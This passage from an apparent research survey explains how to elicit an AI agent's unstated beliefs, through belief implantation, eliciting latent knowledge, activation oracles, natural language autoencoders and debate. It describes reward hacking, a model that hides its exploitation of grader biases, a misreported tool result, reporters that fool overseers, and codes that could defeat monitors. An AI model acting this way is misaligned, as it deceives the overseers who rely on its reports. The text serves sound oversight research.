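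More than one belief can lead to the same behaviour. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models given negative beliefs with models given their positive counterparts. Some differences in behaviour depended on the particular belief, as the researchers had predicted. Others, including how confident the models were and how readily they gave up on hard problems, appeared whichever negative belief a model held, so someone who saw only that a model gave up easily could not tell which belief was responsible.

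### Beliefs that researchers have implanted

Elicitation is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what a model believes. One test is to give a model a false belief and see whether questioning reveals it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic document fine-tuning. To teach a model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), they had an AI write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false figure for granted. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of these documents and ordinary web pages.

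Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and looked for each in tasks that never mentioned it. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. It generally relied on the implanted facts. It also kept most of them when another AI argued against them for four turns, and when the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In a second model, extra time to reason made little difference. When the researchers only stated the false fact in the system prompt, the model also used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. A company that gives its agent the date in the system prompt therefore can't assume that the agent will keep using that date if challenged.

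How deeply the model held a belief depended on how plausible the belief was. One of the least plausible was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

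The answer is therefore less certain than it seems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check whether the model really believes the implanted fact, and that they have only the methods they would use for any other belief. The model may also be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact that appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a success when the model acted on the fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs held up less well under challenge than beliefs implanted one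 at a time. Facts dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, a category that always includes today's date, were especially hard to implant because the model tended to treat them as something it had been told.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the success rate rose further. They warn that this makes the measurement harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide where its premise came from. An engineer's questions would also become harder to trust as a test if developers trained an agent until it passed them.

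A belief can even pass all the usual tests without affecting the model's behaviour as people expect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing the task, for example by copying in the expected answers. Models that learn to do this in training can then misbehave in unrelated ways. If developers tell the model during that training that reward hacking is acceptable, the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. Jose and Stastny hoped that implanting the same belief beforehand would also prevent it. After fine-tuning on about 56,000 documents, the model approved of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the implanted belief.

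Documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences did have the intended effect on later training. Jose and Stastny suggest this worked because the association was new to the model, whereas approval of hacking had to override an old one. They tested one model on one set of tasks, so this explanation is tentative. Even so, an overseer who knows what a model believes today should be cautious about predicting its behavior after the next round of training.

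### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the engineer could see every decision the agent has ever made, she might not be able to work out what year it thinks it is. An agent that believes it is December 2025 and one that knows it is December 2026 will both renew a certificate that expired in 2024 and leave alone one that runs until 2029. They differ only on certificates that expire between those dates, and the log may not contain any.

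Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the extent of this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI acts on a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always chooses the action it expects to turn out best. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people have observed it. The observers know what outcome it wants and have seen the results of every available action, which is more than most overseers know.

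In the example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observers can't tell apart. Only types 1 and 4 have a certain blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. Two world models match on everything in the record but differ on these new patients.

| Patient type | Which treatments work, on record | With the second drug, in one world model | With the second drug, in the other |
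|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

An AI with one world model will choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the other will choose A. The observers cannot determine which AI they have from any amount of data about the original patients.

The data does narrow the possibilities. Two-fifths of the original patients already had the blood pressure in question. Among them, B worked for everyone and A for half, which puts B ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when measured across all patients. Nobody has seen the other three-fifths at that blood pressure, so they could move B's lead by up to 0.6 in either direction:

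0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

With no data, the AI's estimate of B's lead could have been anything from −1 to 1. The new range is smaller, but it still includes both positive and negative values, so the observers can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in more settings can shrink the range, sometimes enough to rule out an action. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any action. Behaviour also can't show whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

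The range widens if the observers are less sure what the AI wants. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients that the medical test does. The lower limit then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observers don't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the test, the limit falls to −1 and the data doesn't help. The hidden-motive completion has the same problem, because the engineer can't infer the agent's beliefs from its actions without some idea of what it wants.

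Unlike the observers, she can create the missing case. A test certificate that expired in April 2026 would distinguish between the two dates, as long as the agent doesn't suspect a test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes the overseer can't create the missing case because she doesn't know what to look for. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos and choose a plan that leaves the diamond in place.

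Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would look perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor may have had to predict the thief's actions, in which case it would contain the knowledge that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to extract that knowledge.

The obvious method is to train a reporter, an additional part that takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People mark its answers in cases where they are sure of the truth. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would get full marks. One translates what the predictor knows into words, and the other gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers are the same whenever people understand what happened, which includes every case people could mark. They differ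 when the diamond has been stolen and a picture of it is in front of the camera, where the second reporter would still say the diamond is safe.

The second reporter fills the gap with the reader's knowledge while appearing to give the model's. Suppose the engineer trains a reporter on log entries that she understands, all from agents with the right date. She then asks it what year the agent with the stale date thinks it is. If the reporter has learned to imitate her, it will say 2026, because that is what she would assume.

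Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and looked for a conceivable case in which each would fail. Better-informed judges with AI assistants would catch more tricks, but the predictor might still know something they all missed. Favouring the simplest reporter that gets full marks works only if translating is simpler than imitating a person, and it might not be if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. Checking that the reporter's answers are consistent isn't enough either, because an imitated person's beliefs can be consistent too. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but no proposal solved the problem.

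A remedy that fails in a conceivable case may still work on real models, so researchers have also run experiments. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of examples in which every measurement indicates success, though in some examples only because of tampering. The task was to pick out the real successes using a model that could predict the measurements. Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the sets but didn't catch every case of tampering.

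Another test could be to implant a belief in the model, such as that bakers use 450°F for cakes. Researchers could then train a reporter only on subjects where the model and its human judges agree, and ask the reporter what temperature the model thinks bakers use. An answer of 350°F would probably mean the reporter is repeating what the judges believe, while 450°F would mean it has passed on a belief they don't share.

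## Reading the unstated premise from the model's internal states

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a thought experiment in which a reporter puts an AI's internal state into words. Researchers have since built tools that do something similar for language models. These tools could help the engineer, because an agent may have acted on a different year from the one it names when she asks, and its decision came from its internal states.

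### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes the lists through dozens of layers, each of which recalculates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. An activation is one of these lists at a particular layer and token. By the middle layers, the activation for "2026" in the certificate note may reflect that the number is a year, that it is an expiry date, and perhaps that it is still some months away.

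Anyone with the model's files can record its activations, though an engineer who rents a commercial model would usually need the developer's help. People can't read these numbers directly, but anything the model computes from the earlier text has to pass through them to affect its next word. A premise it computed along the way should therefore leave a trace. A rule of the kind Hitchcock described might not, because a model could follow a rule built into its weights without representing it in any activation.

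### The missing premise about Texas

Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The obvious unstated premise is that Dallas is in Texas, but the model may not have used it. It could have just learned to associate "capital" and "Dallas" with "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues investigated this in a 2025 experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats that experiment as the best available standard for explaining a model's internal states. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for one concept. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California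 in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

The second step is much better evidence than the first. Researchers usually label a feature by looking for what its most activating texts have in common. If a feature is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, "Texas" is a natural label, but so is "large cities in the southern United States". Even a correct label wouldn't show that the model used the premise, because the feature could be active while the model reached the answer by another route. The replacement tests both whether the label is right and whether the model used the premise. If the feature had stood for southern cities, or had played no part in the answer, there would have been no reason to expect Sacramento. The experiment therefore recovered a used assumption, in Ennis's sense, and not just one that would make the answer reasonable.

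One limit, as Šekrst and Geld point out, is that the Texas feature belongs to a substitute model rather than to Claude. The researchers needed the substitute to draw the graph, so they trained it to imitate Claude but built it so that they could see its parts. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a substitute that misrepresented Claude would tend to predict changes that did not happen.

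The method is also slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* estimates that an experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt. In this case nobody needed the method to find the premise, because the reader, the model and any standard reader would all have supplied Texas. It would be more useful if a model answered "Oklahoma City", because the graph might then show that the model had placed Dallas in Oklahoma.

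### Turning activations into sentences

Two newer methods produce text that an overseer can read directly. The first is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to read. A question to the oracle contains blank positions, where the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to answer questions about a system prompt the oracle couldn't see, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and give the words just before or after the recorded passage.

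They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states.

The second method needs no examples with known answers about the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model, the one they want to read. One becomes a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the other a reconstructor, which turns text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

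1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The verbalizer receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the training procedure adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer still.

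The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstruction objective does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model reading each passage would be "thinking about". This step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer therefore first learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them, and a penalty during the main training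 kept it close to the style it had learned.

### The user who seemed to be Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a user who had written only in English. A reader who relies on her own knowledge will call this a malfunction, since nothing in the prompt asks for Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on one of these conversations, and the resulting descriptions of the model's internal states repeatedly included the premise that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian, which would make replying in Russian considerate.

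The idea appeared in the descriptions before the prompt had reached its one plausible clue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They looked at five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

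The training data is the best evidence in this case because it doesn't depend on the descriptions, but it fits both "the user is Russian" and "this prompt is a translation from Russian". From such examples, a model could learn to recognise English that someone has translated from Russian, and to answer in Russian. Correcting the examples should deal with either premise, so the developers didn't need to choose between them, but someone predicting how the model would treat a Russian who writes fluent English would need to know which one it uses.

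In another case, the descriptions helped researchers choose between an innocent and a worrying way to fill the gap. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It might have trusted its own arithmetic or been deceiving the user about what the tool had returned.

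The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it rests on the descriptions alone, because the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from.

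### Whose knowledge the description contains

A model that describes another model's activations may fill gaps with its own knowledge. If it does, the question of whose knowledge completes an explanation also applies to the description that was supposed to settle it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into a describing model that has had no special training, while LIT first trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. A common test gives the target model text that mentions, say, a country, and asks the describing model for the country's currency. With Llama 3 as both models, LIT averaged 64% correct and Patchscopes 38%.

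Li and colleagues then gave Llama 3 the original text and the question without any activations, and it also got 64% right. With a second model, Ministral, the text alone gave 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a method has found anything inside the target model.

It isn't evidence that the methods fail, either, because the target and the describing model were copies with the same knowledge, so the answers would be the same whichever of them the knowledge came from. To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and controlled which model learned about them. The table averages the scores over six questions, such as a person's favourite food.

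| Which model had learned about the people | Patchscopes | LIT | What a faithful method should score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% | Well above 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% | Well above 0% |
| Only the describing model | 37% | 27% | 0% |

When the describing model had learned about the people, it made almost no difference whether the target had. In the bottom row, scores on single questions ranged from 12% to 50%, although the target had learned nothing about the people. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But even a guess had to use invented words that only the describing model had learned.

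In a related test, the invented people had ordinary names and attributes. LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when the countries were typical of the names, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the countries. The describing model seems to have guessed from the name, much as a human reader would. Li and colleagues used mostly question-answering tasks and small models, with about eight billion parameters each, so larger models might do better.

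Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which the target model saw only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and the oracle had never been trained on facts about the people. Their oracles for openly available models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can sometimes report facts from the target model that they weren't trained on. They are still wrong most of the time, which may be partly due to the target models. Those models answered open questions about the people well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

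The autoencoders have a version of the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents, supposedly from Oxford researchers, about biases in the systems that grade AI models. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with access to the autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases in grading, and some mentioned the Oxford study by name.

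The text used to train the autoencoder didn't mention the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the study too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. This hardly matters for finding out what a model has learned, since the copy's knowledge came from the same documents. But it is a serious problem for explaining one recipe, because the verbalizer could mention the study even if the model was not drawing on it at that moment.

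### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction objective. They imagine a description that names the words an activation goes with, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and says its purpose is to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If someone replaced the purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. The training can therefore reward a description that identifies the activation but is wrong about what it does.

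Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But deleting false claims related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this pattern if the score depends on how close a claim is to the topic and true claims are the closest on average. The deleted claims were also all about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

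Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. In the certificate example, suppose the verbalizer swaps "2025" and "2026" whenever it writes either one, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it begins. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but the engineer always reads the wrong year. The same is true of any other consistent swap of words.

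Such a complete exchange is unlikely in practice, because the verbalizer starts from ordinary English summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Still, reconstructions can score well even when the descriptions are poor. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder that researchers deliberately started off with implausible claims. It explained 68% of the variance, close to the standard version's 70%, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

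Denamganaï then measured what readers can learn from the descriptions. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from a line-up in which the eight other accounts had one or two details wrong. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than it did with irrelevant evidence, and 100% means it always picked the true account. With the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. With the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. Automated readers did much better with the descriptions when the false accounts came from different conversations, scoring between 58% and 74% on the first model. The descriptions are therefore good enough to show what a conversation is about, but often not to settle a detail such as a year.

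The conversation contained all the answers in that test, so nobody would need an autoencoder to find them. Another test is closer to searching for an unstated premise. Denamganaï put a hint in some multiple-choice questions and ran each question again without it, to see whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple statistical classifier could detect this from the activations. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read those descriptions recovered little of the information.

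Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had warned about false details in May, before either criticism. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, which are more reliable than details, and treating the results as hypotheses to check by other means. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly gave the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. In their case studies, they used training data, attribution graphs or interventions to check the descriptions.

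Šekrst and Geld accept this as good practice but argue that it fails where people need it most. If a model in ordinary use conceals an aim, nobody has a record of the true aim to compare with the description, because researchers have such a record only when they planted the aim themselves. This is a serious problem if the premise missing from the certificate note is a hidden motive. It is less serious if the premise is the stale date, because the engineer can change what the agent knows about the date and watch what it does.

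### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the agent the engineer is investigating can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of a model to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it, then trained oracles on activations from the original model or from one of the copies. When tested on copies that were trained only on this game and gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a copy with the same secret.

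A simple classifier could still find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, although the oracle didn't include it in its answers. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example and was never the answer to a question. A stale date would be in the background of everything the agent does, so an oracle trained on the agent might learn to ignore that too. She would do better to start with an oracle trained on the original model.

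She also needs to know when to believe the oracle, which usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to measure an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and 20 secret words. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

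Asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness, worked better. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had more agreement among its twenty samples between 72% and 89% of the time, depending on the oracle. But agreement doesn't show whose knowledge the answer came from, because an oracle that always falls back on its own default assumption about the year will give the same answer all twenty times.

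When the researchers knew the possible answers, they could compare the probabilities the oracle gave to each instead of relying on its free text. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Many of the free-text mistakes had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", even though the oracle had information about the right word. An engineer who already suspects that the date is the missing premise can use this method by listing the likely years, but she can't make such a list if she has no idea which premise is missing. Torrielli and colleagues consider the case where the premise is unknown the hardest and the most important for auditing.

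An autoencoder may be more useful at that stage because it doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the English-speaking user was Russian. They also give more weight to a premise that appears unprompted, since an oracle asked directly about Russian could guess yes.

### Testing a reading of the certificate note

Suppose the engineer has the agent's activations from when it wrote the note, and the autoencoder's descriptions mention December 2025 at several tokens. The verbalizer is a copy of the agent's model, so it probably has the same stale date and might write "2025" about any agent. She can check this by running the agent on the same task with the correct date in its prompt. If the descriptions change with the date, they contain some information about the agent. If they still mention 2025, they may reflect the verbalizer's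 own stale date, or the agent may have ignored the prompt, as some of van Adrichem and colleagues' models did when choosing their verbs. To distinguish these, she should look at whether the agent renews the certificate.

Next she needs to know whether the date affected the decision. The reconstructor makes this easier to test than in the Texas example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a carrot, and the descriptions suggested it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended.

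The engineer could change 2025 to 2026 in the same way, and try a random change of the same size for comparison. An agent with a stale date should now renew the certificate. An agent that knows the date and expects automatic renewal should still leave it alone, and so should one that wants the certificate to lapse. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, she has learned little, because even the rhyme experiment often failed.

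A renewal would not quite prove that the agent had thought it was 2025. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded to the added content as it would to a new instruction. Adding 2026 might likewise work like telling the agent the date. To test whether the agent had been relying on 2025, the engineer should also suppress the part of the activation that seems to represent that year and see whether the decision becomes less stable.

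Telling the agent the date takes less work and gives similar evidence, so she should try that first. Working with activations is worthwhile when a question might tip the agent off, or when its answers have already failed to match its actions. If the descriptions change with the agent's date and altering the represented date changes the decision, she has good reason to treat the stale date as the premise the agent used for this certificate, though she would need to test other decisions separately.

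She can infer much less from what the descriptions leave out. Each one covers a single token at a single layer, and what it mentions can depend on the layer. In the experiment with the invented Oxford study, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token is impractical in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agent's log can easily be longer than that, so a motive may go unmentioned because nobody read the activation that contained it.

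## Bringing the unstated premise into the open through debate

An engineer who cannot search the agent's activations for a missing premise can give another AI a reason to find it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

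"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, assuming that she can travel to either place. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Nobody had to guess the judge's assumption, because Alice could gain by challenging it.

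In the certificate case, an opponent could respond to the agent's note by citing the server's clock, which shows that March 2026 was nine months ago. An agent with a stale date must then dispute the clock or concede. If the agent instead defends its note by citing a renewal job, the opponent can ask to see the job.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange about a large change to a program. The reviewing AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The coding AI defends the function by citing a software library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company has a different version of the library installed. The coding AI had assumed that the documentation matched the installed version, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the change.

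The judge follows only one line of argument, so she relies on the debaters to choose the right one. She may need to check very little, as an example from Irving and colleagues shows. Alice must state how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This works because Bob can always tell which half is wrong.

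A debate shows whether the certificate needs renewing, but it may not show why the agent left it alone. When its original reason is attacked, the agent can switch to a better one. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, notes that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its answer. Debate therefore tends to uncover needed assumptions, in Ennis's sense, more reliably than used ones. *Debate update* also describes a form of cross-examination that could help uncover used assumptions. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked, so it can't tailor its answers to the attack.

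This assumes that the opponent knows about the hidden belief, that exposing it helps the opponent win, and that the judge can assess it once it is stated.

### Debaters with the same false belief

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that neither can get away with lies the other is too weak to refute. This works poorly when the unstated premise is a stale date, because both copies use December 2025 as the current date, neither mentions it, and the engineer may take their agreement as confirmation.

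They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines debate with tools for inspecting the opponent's internals. Either could help a debater catch a lie. But if both debaters believe it is 2025, neither would find that belief suspicious in the other.

A model from another company may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although nobody has publicly described a direct relationship between them. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the correlation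 between two models' average errors on each question was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Pairs from the same model family were not detectably more alike than other pairs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives more reason for hope, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In a debate, a model that was alone in being right could argue its case instead of being outvoted. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, though, and a model that guessed would have few reasons to offer.

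An outdated belief about the date is one of the easier shared beliefs to challenge, because models' training texts end at different times. An opponent with a knowledge cutoff in June 2026 should be able to point out that March 2026 has passed. Access to the server's clock would be better still, since it doesn't depend on the opponent's training.

### Whether exposing a belief helps a debater win

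A debater gains by exposing an opponent's belief only if the judge will hold it against the opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) measured what models believed and then let them choose which position to defend. The models tended to choose the position that suited the judge's described persona over the one they had believed. This was not the best way to win, because they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

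The engineer benefits from this tendency when she is right about the date. But when the judge is wrong, like the physicists who marked GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as errors, both debaters may take her side. Irving and colleagues deliberately allow both to give the same answer so that neither has to lie, but this means there may be nobody to argue for a fact the judge doesn't believe. They recognised a related problem, that refuting a falsehood the judge already accepts may require premises that both debaters share and she does not.

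### Judges who cannot see what the debaters see

In the first experiments, Irving and colleagues deliberately limited what the judge knew. The judge was a simple program that had to identify pictures of handwritten digits. When it saw six random pixels of the digit, it identified 59.4% of the pictures correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9%. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what was in them.

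Later experiments replaced the pictures with long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people with limited access to a text judged answers to questions about it, while the debaters could quote from it. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in this experiment and two from 2024, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Similarly, an engineer who reads one agent's account of its own decision has no opponent to point out what the agent left out.

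One of those two, Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, also hid the text from the judges. Non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy with debate. In the other, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges on a much wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Much of the early improvement may therefore have come from letting judges see passages they could trust. The engineer can get the same benefit from a server clock, but many of a model's beliefs about the world have no passage to quote.

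### Judges who start with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, who could cite reference sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

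| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Debate's lead over consultancy came mainly from judges who were right to begin with. Among judges who were confident and right, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those who were confident and wrong, 33.3% corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, though this difference could also be due to chance. Debate was therefore better at protecting true beliefs than at correcting false ones. This helps an engineer who knows the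 date and faces a persuasive agent, but it helps less if her own belief is false.

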